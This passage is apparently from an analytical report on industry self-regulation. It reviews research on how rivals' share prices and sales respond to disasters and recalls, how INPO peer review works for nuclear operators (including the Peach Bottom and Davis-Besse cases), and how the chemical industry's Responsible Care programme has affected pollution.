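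Kalra and colleagues think that investors marked shares down partly because they did not yet know how bad the news was, and marked them up again as it became clearer. The rebound after Bhopal began more than a week after the leak, so a study that stopped at day five would have recorded the loss but not the recovery. The 1.1 percent loss that Barnett and King found after accidents in the late 1980s could also have been temporary.

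Investors distinguished between chemical companies to some extent. Blacconiere and Patten (1994), in *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value*, also found that the share prices of Union Carbide's rivals fell significantly, but the fall was smaller for firms that had disclosed more about environmental matters in earlier financial reports. Disclosure may have reassured investors, or well-run firms may have disclosed more because they had less to hide, in which case disclosure only indicated which firms were less exposed.

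Most of the early studies that Aktar (2005) reviews in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Nuclear Accidents* found that Three Mile Island did more lasting damage. In 1983, Hill and Schneeweis compared 34 utilities with nuclear plants to 30 without, and found the largest losses among those with the most nuclear exposure. Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983) studied 83 utilities in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*. Five weeks after the accident, the utilities' shares were down 4 percent on average, and shares of those with at least a fifth of their capacity in nuclear power were down 6.6 percent. Lenders also demanded higher interest from all electric utilities, especially nuclear ones.

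Bowen and colleagues also separately examined utilities with reactors from Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the one at Three Mile Island. If investors had mainly feared a fault common to that company's reactors, these utilities should have lost far more than other nuclear utilities. They lost 6.9 percent, barely more than the 6.6 percent for all utilities that relied heavily on nuclear power. The comparison is rough because the two groups overlap, but it suggests that investors were worried about nuclear power in general rather than one manufacturer's design.

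Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983) disagreed in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*. They followed 17 utilities that operated reactors and 28 without nuclear plants, week by week, for more than a year after the accident. Neither group's shares drifted from their expected path. Only the shares of General Public Utilities, which owned Three Mile Island, fell steadily. A later version, *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, presents their method as an improvement on that of Bowen and colleagues because it allows for changes in a share's riskiness and for links between one week's return and the next.

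But once Chen and colleagues made those adjustments, the loss was no longer statistically significant even at General Public Utilities, which had cut its dividend and warned its shareholders of bankruptcy. A test that cannot detect harm there is unlikely to detect a loss of a few percent at other utilities, so the disagreement does little to weaken the earlier findings, though it leaves open how long the losses lasted.

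### When rivals gain

A failure can also drive customers from the firm responsible to its competitors. A competitor's share price reflects only the net effect, so a small fall may mean that a large gain in business nearly offset a serious scare.

Studies of product recalls have found both losses and gains for rivals. As Barnett and King recount, Jarrell and Peltzman reported in 1985 that when one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the recalling company. Yet *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, which covers 1,460 American recalls from 1990 to 2014, reports that rivals' shares briefly rose. Newer research has not settled the question, and a review by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) cites a 2021 study by Liu and Varki in which rivals lost.

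Sales figures show more directly what customers do. In 2007 American regulators announced 212 recalls of toys and other children's products. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, found large sales losses at toy makers that had recalled nothing. Makers that did have recalls lost sales in the types of toy involved, but the researchers found no sign that sales of their dissimilar toys fell as a result. Parents seem to have grouped toys more by type than by brand.

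Buyers grouped cars by country after Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had fitted diesel cars with software to cheat emissions tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimated that the scandal cut the other German carmakers' annual sales in the United States by 34.6 percent and lowered the value buyers placed on each of their cars by about $2,057. The researchers compared the change at German carmakers with the change at others over the same period. That comparison alone could exaggerate the harm, because carmakers from other countries may have picked up some of the lost buyers, so they also estimated a model of which cars people choose when their first choice becomes less attractive. INSEAD Knowledge describes a further check using Twitter, where posts about the other German makers became less positive but no more negative, while negative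 posts about Volkswagen rose sharply.

A disaster at a small firm is more likely to hurt its rivals than an equally frightening one at a large firm, because the small firm has fewer customers for them to win. Suppose a firm with 20 percent of the market loses half its customers to rivals after a disaster. The rivals' sales rise by 10/80, or 12.5 percent, so they gain overall unless the scare also drives away more than an eighth of their original customers. If the firm had only 5 percent of the market, the rivals would gain just 2.6 percent, and a much milder scare would leave them worse off.

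The effect on rivals also depends on the kind of failure. A loose bolt on one model of car suggests little about other makers' cars, and a buyer who still needs a car will choose one of those. Shoppers worried by contaminated spinach, by contrast, can avoid salad altogether. Electricity customers in 1979 usually could not change supplier, so other nuclear utilities had no prospect of winning customers from the owner of Three Mile Island, even though they shared the blame for the accident. Producers of other fuels are more likely to gain from a nuclear accident. Aktar notes that shares in the heavy oil industry rose after Chernobyl.

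A company that expects to gain customers when a rival fails has no reason to help that rival fix its faults, so self-regulation makes most sense in industries where every company expects to be hurt by another's failure.

### Lost trust, new law and changed conduct

A fall in a rival's share price does not show whether investors feared lost customers, more expensive insurance, new laws or a similar accident at the rival's own plant. Researchers can narrow down the reasons by comparing firms that differ in their exposure to each risk.

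Aktar made such a comparison for 99 American utilities after Chernobyl. Over three days they lost an average of 2.1 percent of their stock-market value, about $7 billion in total, while those with no nuclear power lost almost nothing. Utilities with reactors under construction lost 4.5 percent, and those already in dispute with regulators over nuclear plants lost 5.6 percent. These gaps remained after allowing for each company's existing nuclear capacity. The pattern suggests that investors feared regulation, since new rules can delay an unfinished reactor or make it more expensive, even though it cannot melt down.

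After Three Mile Island, utilities with more people living within ten miles of their reactors lost somewhat more market value, although the evidence for this is weak. Utilities with more people nearby did not lose more after Chernobyl. Aktar suggests that by 1986 investors expected regulators to burden all nuclear plants alike, regardless of the danger each posed.

Investors had good reason to expect new rules after an accident. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat Three Mile Island as the start of a sudden and permanent increase in safety regulation, which came as state commissions also became less willing to let utilities recover their costs. The effects of lost trust and new law are easier to separate in Germany after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, because the accident and the political response came at different times. *The financial impact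 of the Fukushima reactor meltdown on the stock returns of German nuclear power providers* reports that shares fell after the meltdown and again when Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a change of policy. The second fall shows that law mattered in its own right. The first could reflect either effect, since investors may have guessed what the government would do. Trust and law are also not fully separate, because politicians often act when voters have lost confidence.

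A rival's manager may not notice a 1 percent stock-market loss that disappears within a month, or may respond with advertising. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, measured safety directly, using records of 27 car makers from 1995 to 2011. Larger recalls led to fewer later injuries and recalls, partly because the cars became more reliable. These improvements were at the companies that had issued the recalls, not at their rivals.

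## How nuclear operators police one another

After Three Mile Island, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The plants have since become far more reliable, but it is harder to establish how much INPO contributed, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the electricity market were also changing operators' behaviour.

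### Founding a body of their own

William S. Lee, who introduced himself as INPO's chairman at an early briefing to the NRC, called each licensee a hostage of each other licensee. The best-known book about INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), echoes the remark in its title. The companies depended on one another financially as well as for their reputations. Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power, points out that the Price-Anderson Act, the federal nuclear liability law, had in effect made them one another's insurers.

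Two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, President Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission to investigate it. The commission told the industry that it "must also set and police its own standards of excellence." Accounts differ on whether INPO came before or after this advice. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, dates its creation to December 1979, two months after the recommendation. Blandford and May (2012), in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, date it to two weeks after the accident. Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reports that the utilities acted without federal direction and that the Kemeny Commission then endorsed INPO as suitable for setting standards. The dates are compatible if the utilities agreed on the plan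 in the spring and opened the institute in December. Even in the spring, they knew that a presidential inquiry was under way, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes the industry's reforms as an attempt to head off more onerous government action.

INPO took its agenda from the Kemeny Commission's criticisms. Executives had treated a nuclear plant much like a coal plant and focused mainly on its output. Operators had assumed that a plant was safe if it met the written rules. Companies had not learned from one another's mishaps, and many staff lacked professional standards. INPO chose Eugene Wilkinson as its first chief executive. He was a retired admiral from the navy's nuclear programme, which had an outstanding safety record.

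The utilities control INPO and pay for it. In 2007 its board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member companies, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Its budget that year was $81.6 million, mostly from dues based on each member's number of sites and reactors. INPO matches industry salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as the people they inspect. It does not lobby or campaign for nuclear power, on the grounds that this would damage its credibility.

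### Inspection by people from other plants

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years through peer review, with staff from other operators joining the inspection team. In the oil spill commission's description from around 2010, each team has about 20 people. A third are permanent INPO inspectors, a third are utility employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection.

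The team spends two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site. It then takes a week to write its report, and perhaps another to review it with INPO's president. On site, the team examines operations, maintenance, engineering and training. It watches the operators handle simulated problems and, if the timing allows, observes a real startup or shutdown. It also looks for problems that cross departments, such as workers' reluctance to report mistakes.

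The team judges the plant against objectives that INPO writes with the industry's help. The objectives describe excellent performance in broad terms and are often more demanding than federal rules. INPO avoids checklists because they encourage people to tick boxes. This makes the verdict partly subjective, but good paperwork alone is less likely to impress a visitor who does the same job at another plant. The plant must answer each criticism with a plan, and the next team checks whether the plan worked. Visitors also take ideas back to their own plants, and in 2006 the utilities lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments.

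INPO also evaluates how plants train their staff. It has run a national training academy since 1985, but a separate board decides whether to accredit each plant's training programmes, which cover jobs from shift manager to chemistry technician. The board meets in panels of five, with at most two members from utilities, and can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. The NRC relies on this system so heavily that Scott Morris, a former official, said the agency had delegated some of its authority to INPO (Camacho, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026).

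Between inspections, members report equipment failures and other mishaps to INPO, which circulates the lessons on a private network without naming the plant. After a serious event, INPO recommends specific changes, and its teams later check that every plant has made them. This process addresses faults shared across plants, such as the relief valve that had failed elsewhere before Three Mile Island. Members agree not to use the information for commercial advantage, a promise that became more important when deregulation turned some of them into competitors. After Chernobyl, operators founded a world association that shares experience in a similar way but has less authority.

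### Grades, embarrassment and insurance

In 1983 INPO prepared a set of indicators on each plant for its annual meeting of chief executives. One was an overall judgment of the plant's performance, which eventually became a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). Around 2010, about 40 percent of plants had a 1, 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4.

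At the annual meeting, usually in November, INPO's president takes the chief executives into a private room and tells them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. Others with low grades usually describe what they are doing to improve, and colleagues may offer to lend them staff. One executive told researchers that this gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer." At dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, an honour a former chief nuclear officer compared to an Academy Award. The audience matters because these executives know enough to recognise a weak excuse and would all suffer from an accident at the plant under discussion.

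The grades do not show whether the industry as a whole has improved, because INPO has raised its standards over the years and the number of plants graded 1 or 2 has stayed about the same.

Embarrassment would be a weak penalty if a company could easily avoid it by resigning from INPO, but insurance makes resigning expensive. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer, so the utilities that own it pay for each other's losses. It covers plant damage, decontamination and interruptions to the power supply. NEIL's staff may read the grades at INPO's office, and plants with better grades pay lower premiums. A utility that leaves INPO must promptly notify NEIL and show how it will obtain equivalent oversight. The oil spill commission found that no utility had ever left, and that NEIL's board would quickly discuss ending the insurance of one that did. *When Does Regulation by Insurance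 Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers a mutual insurer for AI developers.

INPO's procedure for an uncooperative member begins with talks between chief executives, moves on to the member's board of directors and ends with suspension. INPO wrote in 2007 that it had never needed to suspend a member, and that suspension would limit a utility's ability to obtain insurance. In the five-firm example, the largest usable penalty was the value of membership to the offender, and that value is high for a nuclear utility.

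### Peach Bottom

But private pressure failed for more than two years at Peach Bottom, Philadelphia Electric's plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out this history in a confidential letter to a company board member in January 1988. The company's president then forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

In December 1984 an INPO team found clear evidence that the plant's performance was declining, and INPO told the chief executive. INPO sent the next team early, a year later, and it found standards "unacceptably low." INPO gave the plant a grade of 5. The company's managers were defensive. Pate wrote to the chief executive and met him privately, and a small team returned to check on progress. The NRC was also pressing the chief executive. Its June 1986 assessment criticised management for complacency and a defensive attitude, and its chairman met him that November.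 By then INPO had seen some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

Late in 1986 the company hired six General Electric engineers to help make the control-room crews more professional, but the crews resented them. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to the company's managers and, when that failed, to the NRC. According to NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the agency learned on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping on duty. A week later it ordered the one running reactor to shut down. The other was already closed for refuelling. In testimony to the Senate, the NRC (1988) described the misconduct as pervasive and known to supervisors. Witnesses interviewed by the company described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

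The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown. Pate's letter does not support this. He had every reason to claim credit for INPO, but he wrote that the engineers had alerted the NRC. The commission also reports that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom received a 5 about 15 months before the NRC's order and kept running. The NRC was also slow to act. According to TMI-Alert, a local watchdog group, an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls in 1985, but the agency did not charge the company with a violation.

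INPO had more influence once the plant was closed, because Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC's permission to restart it. The company asked INPO to assemble a panel of five industry advisers, but sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. The company blamed the plant's staff and at first refused to show INPO the interviews. In September 1987 INPO rated the plant 5 again. In a January letter, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and complained that nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held responsible. He asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

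The president resigned about three weeks later, and the chief executive retired in April. The co-owners sued for damages that summer. The NRC's $1.25 million fine was the largest in its history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989), but the shutdown had already cost the company more than $90 million by August 1988. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989, after what the company called radical changes (Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*).

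Rees, who drew on well over a hundred interviews, presents INPO as a surprising success for what he calls communitarian regulation, which relies on industrial morality and peer pressure. At Peach Bottom, that pressure changed the company's leadership only after the NRC had closed the plant. INPO's experts insisted that the problem lay at headquarters, which made it difficult for the company to dismiss a few operators and move on, as it might have done after the closure alone. Other executives learned from the case that they could lose their jobs for defying INPO. The plant's own reform was less complete, since supervisors later tolerated security guards sleeping on the job. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* contrasts the 1987 shutdown with the mild finding that the NRC issued over the guards in 2008.

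### Better results and their possible causes

INPO reports that the typical plant of the early 1980s had a capacity factor of 63 percent, the share of its maximum possible output that it generated over a year. By 2007 the median was above 91 percent, a gain equal to about 102 more days of full output a year. Over the same period, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from six a year at a typical plant to none at most plants. Workers' collective radiation dose and the industrial accident rate both fell to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

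These figures come from INPO itself, and some measure safety better than others. An emergency shutdown usually means that something has gone wrong, so a drop in emergency shutdowns is good evidence that safety has improved. The capacity factor mainly measures commercial success, and an operator can raise it by postponing an inspection that requires a shutdown.

No American reactor has melted down since 1979, but luck could explain that. If 100 reactors each had a 1 in 4,000 chance of a meltdown in any year, the chance of no meltdowns in 40 years would be 37 percent. If the risk were twice as high, the chance of no meltdowns would still be about 14 percent.

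Every American nuclear utility has belonged to INPO since INPO was founded, so researchers cannot measure its effect by comparing members with non-members. They can only look at what else changed over the same period.

Public regulation became much tougher after the accident. The Nation, a magazine critical of the industry, reports that the NRC hired 146 inspectors and that a new law brought harsher penalties. It also reports that the NRC relaxed its enforcement in the 1990s under pressure from Congress, and that fines had fallen markedly by the end of the decade. Plants were still performing far better in 2007 than in the early 1980s, which suggests that fear of fines was not the only cause of the improvement. This is only weak evidence for INPO's influence, because equipment and training from the stricter period would have remained useful.

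New equipment also helped. Leaks in steam generators were a major cause of lost output in the early 1980s, and INPO attributes part of the later improvement to replacement steam generators. The effect of the new equipment is hard to separate from that of INPO's own work, because its teams began checking in 1996 how plants inspected and maintained their steam generators. Progress was also uneven. Serious failures of the main electrical generators doubled between 1999 and 2003, and INPO began special visits to address them.

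The best evidence concerns the profit motive. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram 2011) describes how many states deregulated their electricity markets from the late 1990s and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers. A regulated utility's profit could depend more on how much it had invested than on how well it ran the plant, whereas an independent producer loses sales whenever its reactor is down. Later work by Davis and Wolfram, cited in *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019), found that the plants that were sold improved their capacity factors much more than those that stayed with regulated utilities.

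Some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety, but Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that safety improved after the sales. It compared changes in several safety measures at the reactors that utilities sold with changes at the others over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected both groups equally. Hausman's summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), concludes more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved. It reasons that an owner in a competitive market gains by avoiding incidents. Wolak and Taylor credit INPO with thorough monitoring and strong incentives, but warn that restructuring has created new conflicts between public safety and owners' finances.

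INPO inspected both groups of reactors, so its presence alone cannot explain why one group improved more. Reactors had also improved before the late 1990s, too early for deregulation to be the cause. Camacho cites a 1998 study in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's first 19 years and credited its work with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

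Much of INPO's advice therefore paid for itself. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a plant that went from six shutdowns a year to none would save about $60 million annually. Blandford and May found that after nuclear accidents, companies more often adopted lessons that made their plants efficient than lessons, such as building better flood defences, that required immediate spending against an uncertain disaster. Fear of a rival's accident helps explain why utilities founded INPO and opened their plants to one another, but it is less clear that this fear made them spend money on safety that they would not have recovered.

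### A hole at Davis-Besse

On 16 February 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shut down for refuelling, and workers found that corrosion had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. The steel had been six inches thick, but in places only a stainless-steel lining three-eighths of an inch thick still contained the reactor's pressurised water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and the plant would have needed its emergency cooling system. Engineers also worried that the nearby control rods might then have failed to shut the reactor down.

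Blandford and May blame the plant's owner, the NRC and INPO. Staff had seen signs of corrosion but did not act on them, probably because the company put production first. Foreign operators had already had related problems. Spreading such knowledge was one of INPO's main tasks, but the problems were not widely known in the American industry. In 2006 two former employees and a contractor faced criminal charges over safety violations and a cover-up.

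INPO's grades did not reflect the danger at Davis-Besse in 2002. INPO wrote in 2007 that no plant had received a 5, its worst grade, for more than a decade, so Davis-Besse cannot have received one. Peer reviewers can miss a fault for the same reasons as a plant's own staff, especially if someone is hiding the evidence.

The corrosion began with cracks in an alloy that was common in American reactors, so other operators had reason to fear for their own equipment as well as their reputations. INPO sent every plant an account of the failure with recommendations, and its teams checked that each plant had acted on them. In 2004, INPO published principles for safety culture. Better inspection methods helped workers at a Texas plant find an unexpected leak under a reactor vessel in 2003. The NRC's own inquiry produced 51 recommendations, and the agency accepted 49. Congress's auditors still concluded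 in May 2004 that the NRC needed to resolve the problems more aggressively.

### Who may see the grades

INPO and its members keep evaluation reports confidential, so people who lived near Davis-Besse could not look up the plant's grade. Members also avoid using the reports in lawsuits. In 1988 Pennsylvania's governor ordered Philadelphia Electric and INPO to release files on Peach Bottom, but the company appealed.

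Blandford and May defend the secrecy, arguing that inspectors can criticise a plant freely if they know their words will not appear in a newspaper, and that managers can respond quickly without worrying about how the public will interpret them. Incidents and operating results remain public. INPO also notifies the NRC when it finds serious problems at a plant and encourages plants to let the agency see their evaluations.

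Secrecy is easier to justify for the detailed reports, which depend on employees speaking openly, than for the grades. NEIL uses the grades to set premiums, and Blandford and May report that investors use them to assess utilities' shares, so the people who would have to evacuate in an accident have the least access to them. Secrecy also preserves the shared reputation that made INPO necessary, because outsiders who cannot see which plants are well run will keep judging them together. Publishing the grades would let good operators distinguish themselves, but it would also give them less reason to help bad ones and give plants more reason to hide faults from visiting inspectors.

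### The newcomers of 2026

By 2026 dozens of companies were exploring new reactors in the United States, and most had never built one. Camacho reported in April that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. Three others left the possibility open, including Aalo Atomics, whose adviser said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. The other four did not reply or did not say whether they planned to join.

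This count may exaggerate the newcomers' reluctance. Besides the nine, several other companies with new designs were in INPO's supplier programme, and INPO was in contact with a dozen more. Many developers were years from generating electricity, and INPO had built its methods around large conventional reactors. A visit from 20 inspectors is a bigger burden for a company with one small reactor than for a utility with many reactors.

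On 21 July TerraPower, which is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, announced that INPO had accepted it as an operating member. Nuclear News reports that it was the first advanced reactor company to join. But TerraPower already belonged to the supplier programme and was not one of the nine pilot companies, so its decision is weak evidence about theirs. The number of newcomers was also growing. In August the Energy Department's reactor innovation centre selected 13 more projects from 12 companies (Patel, 2026, *NRIC Adds 13 Projects to Nuclear Energy Launch Pad*). POWER's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports that five reactor designs achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction between June and early November.

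The NRC was planning to inspect power plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and described INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does." That is a reasonable argument for treating INPO's findings as useful evidence about existing plants, all of which are members. But intrusive reviews did not fix the problems at Peach Bottom while it was running, and INPO cannot order a reactor to close or inspect a company that declines to join. If the NRC reduces its own inspections because INPO is effective, it may weaken the regulatory backstop that helped make INPO effective.

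The startups' replies to Camacho were about timing and whether INPO's model suited small reactors. In the published replies, none of the startups denied that one company's accident could hurt the others. Morris, the former NRC official, thinks newcomers question any expense that doesn't directly contribute to profit and have not yet seen how INPO can make a plant more reliable. Startups also have less to lose from a rival's accident than established utilities do. If the public turned against nuclear power, a utility could lose income from several reactors, while a startup with one prototype has little income to lose. Most of the damage from a startup's own accident would fall on other companies.

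Not having lived through 1979 cannot be the whole explanation, because few of today's utility executives can have been running companies then. INPO's meetings and the utilities' insurer have regularly reinforced these executives' sense of a shared fate, and the Fukushima disaster renewed it in 2011. Startups may acquire it in the same way, since insurers use INPO's practices to help decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Many startups also want to operate their own plants and need help with training, which INPO can provide. But a company that has not yet sought insurance or an operating licence can ignore INPO with few consequences, even while it is testing its first reactor.

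## What Responsible Care required and whether members behaved better

Researchers can compare members of the chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, with non-members, which they cannot do for the nuclear industry. Of the roughly 1,500 American chemical firms that King and Lenox studied, only about 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, though these were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants. Research has not shown that membership reduced pollution on average. There is some evidence that it prevented accidents, but the estimates are less certain than they look.

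### Codes of practice

The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association started Responsible Care in the mid-1980s. Members of its American counterpart, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (later renamed the American Chemistry Council), ratified the programme in October 1989. The American association had about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output, and it required all of them to take part in Responsible Care or leave.

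The association was responding to a sharp fall in public approval. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's own polls showed that people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution prevention, process safety, employees' health and safety, distribution, relations with the local community, and product stewardship, which means looking after a product even once customers have it. The codes listed what firms had to manage without requiring specific results. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste but set no amount.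 King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices.

Members adopted outreach more consistently than any other part of the programme. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes a 1995 study of 16 mid-sized members. Nearly all had involved their employees more in community relations, and many interviewees thought this was the whole purpose of Responsible Care. All 16 had also begun to audit the companies that transported their chemicals. The effects inside the plants varied widely. Some firms only wrote down what they were already doing, while senior managers at others used the programme to rethink how they handled safety and pollution.

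The industry advertised the programme with the slogan "Don't trust us, track us." Sceptics thought publicity was the programme's purpose, and Gunningham mentions their complaints about pictures of dolphins beside oil tankers. But he also quotes an executive who said the big companies had realised they could not "advertise their way out of it," because explosions are impossible to hide. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, cite Michael Givel, who used formerly confidential association documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort meant to hold off regulation. The executive's account and Givel's could both be true, since the association had many members, and those that wanted safer plants and those that wanted better publicity all had reason to support the programme.

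### Reports that nobody checked

Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. At first there was no deadline for implementing the codes, and only a consultant who compiled the results knew how each company was doing. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." INPO, by contrast, had the backing of an insurer and a federal regulator.

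Some of the programme's supporters wanted stricter reporting. In 1992 Robert Kennedy, the chief executive of Union Carbide, conceded that critics of self-reporting "have a point." He said that companies were using different definitions and time periods, and that the industry needed reports that outsiders could verify plant by plant, much as auditors check a balance sheet.

Nash recounts how the association tightened its oversight in stages. In 1996 it gave members until the end of 1999 to implement every practice and began to give a board committee the names of companies that were falling behind. Board members and staff contacted these companies, and some of the companies reportedly left the association under the pressure. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and to circulate the ranking among them. Members could also invite a team of industry managers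 and outsiders, including someone from the local community, to review their management. About half had done so by July 2000. The team checked, for instance, whether a company had a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company decided who could read the team's report.

Chemical distributors, who buy from manufacturers and sell to smaller customers, accepted much stricter rules than manufacturers did. Their association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier. It expelled nine more after 1998, when it made independent site audits compulsory. The manufacturers' codes required them to check their distributors, and a manufacturer could stop supplying a distributor that failed. Many distributors also preferred a single recognised audit to a separate inspection by each supplier. Manufacturers could not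 put the same pressure on one another, because a company cannot punish a competitor by taking its business elsewhere.

### The move to outside auditors

In 2002 the American Chemistry Council announced that it would require every member to get certified by independent auditors. Certification began in 2005. Members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

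There are several accounts of what prompted the change. A draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that government rules covered 13 percent of the programme's original activities in 1988 but 75 percent by 2002. Membership therefore no longer proved much, outsiders were losing interest, and some companies had begun to distance themselves from the programme. Customers were also asking for outside audits. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their main suppliers to obtain certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, and Ford doubted that the chemical industry's own reviews were equivalent. The new system let members satisfy both Responsible Care and ISO 14001 with one audit.

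In an article for the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King gives his research with Lenox some of the credit for changes to the programme. He writes that the association resisted their findings at first but then changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a way to discipline members that did not comply. King has a stake in this account, though he says a federal report supports it.

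The auditors certify that a company has a system for setting environmental and safety goals and measuring its progress towards them, but they do not require it to keep emissions or accidents below any particular level.

### Why members and non-members are hard to compare

Most of the research on members' conduct uses the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database begun in 1987. A plant with at least ten employees must report its yearly releases of each listed chemical that it handles in large quantities. The companies supply the figures themselves. Because the listed chemicals differ enormously in how dangerous they are, researchers weight each pound by its toxicity. King and Lenox based their weights on the thresholds at which companies must report an accidental spill, so a pound of the most toxic substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, a relatively harmless solvent.

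They also had to account for each plant's size and type, so for each year and each narrow line of business, they estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally release. A plant that released more than this counted as dirtier than its peers, even if a larger plant released more in total.

Self-selection is harder to deal with because firms chose whether to belong to the association, so members might have differed from non-members even if Responsible Care had never existed. King and Lenox found that members were larger, more specialised in chemicals and better known. They measured how well known a company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands. Members also worked in dirtier sectors and polluted more than other firms in the same sectors.

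This could bias a comparison in either direction. If dirty firms had ignored cheap ways to cut pollution, they would have improved quickly even without the programme, making it look more effective than it was. The programme would look less effective than it was if those firms were dirty because they had old equipment that was expensive to replace, since they would have improved slowly anyway.

### Pollution

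King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. After allowing for size, type of business and earlier pollution, they found that members improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and it improved faster after 1990. But members improved no faster after the programme began than before, so the acceleration came from firms outside it. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards non-members. Publishing every plant's emissions could also explain why non-members improved, though members' emissions were published too.

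In a stricter test, King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between firms. Members' slower improvement was then no longer statistically significant. This test can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left after 1990, and few did, so it could have missed a real effect. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that membership slowed progress, and more confident that it did not speed progress up.

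Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve the problem with instrumental variables. An instrument is something that makes a firm more likely to join but affects a plant's pollution in no other way. In their example, Dow faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow must spend that money anyway, so joining Responsible Care costs it less. When it joins, all its plants become members, including one in Louisiana that faced no such pressure. If the Louisiana plant's pollution then changes, the programme is a likely cause. They also used the fact that some firms had joined the association for its lobbying and other services before Responsible Care existed.

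Neither instrument is perfect. Dow might respond to pressure in New Jersey by tightening its rules everywhere, which would reduce pollution in Louisiana even without the programme. Long-standing members might also own older plants. Statistical checks found no sign of such problems, but as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger acknowledge, no test can prove that an instrument is valid.

Their draft covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, was about 20 percent higher than that of similar non-members before the correction and 3 to 5 percent higher after it. The corrected gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero, with plausible effects ranging from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. Most of the apparent harm therefore came from the kind of firm that joined.

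The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms and was more critical of the programme. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase would offset three to four years of that decline.

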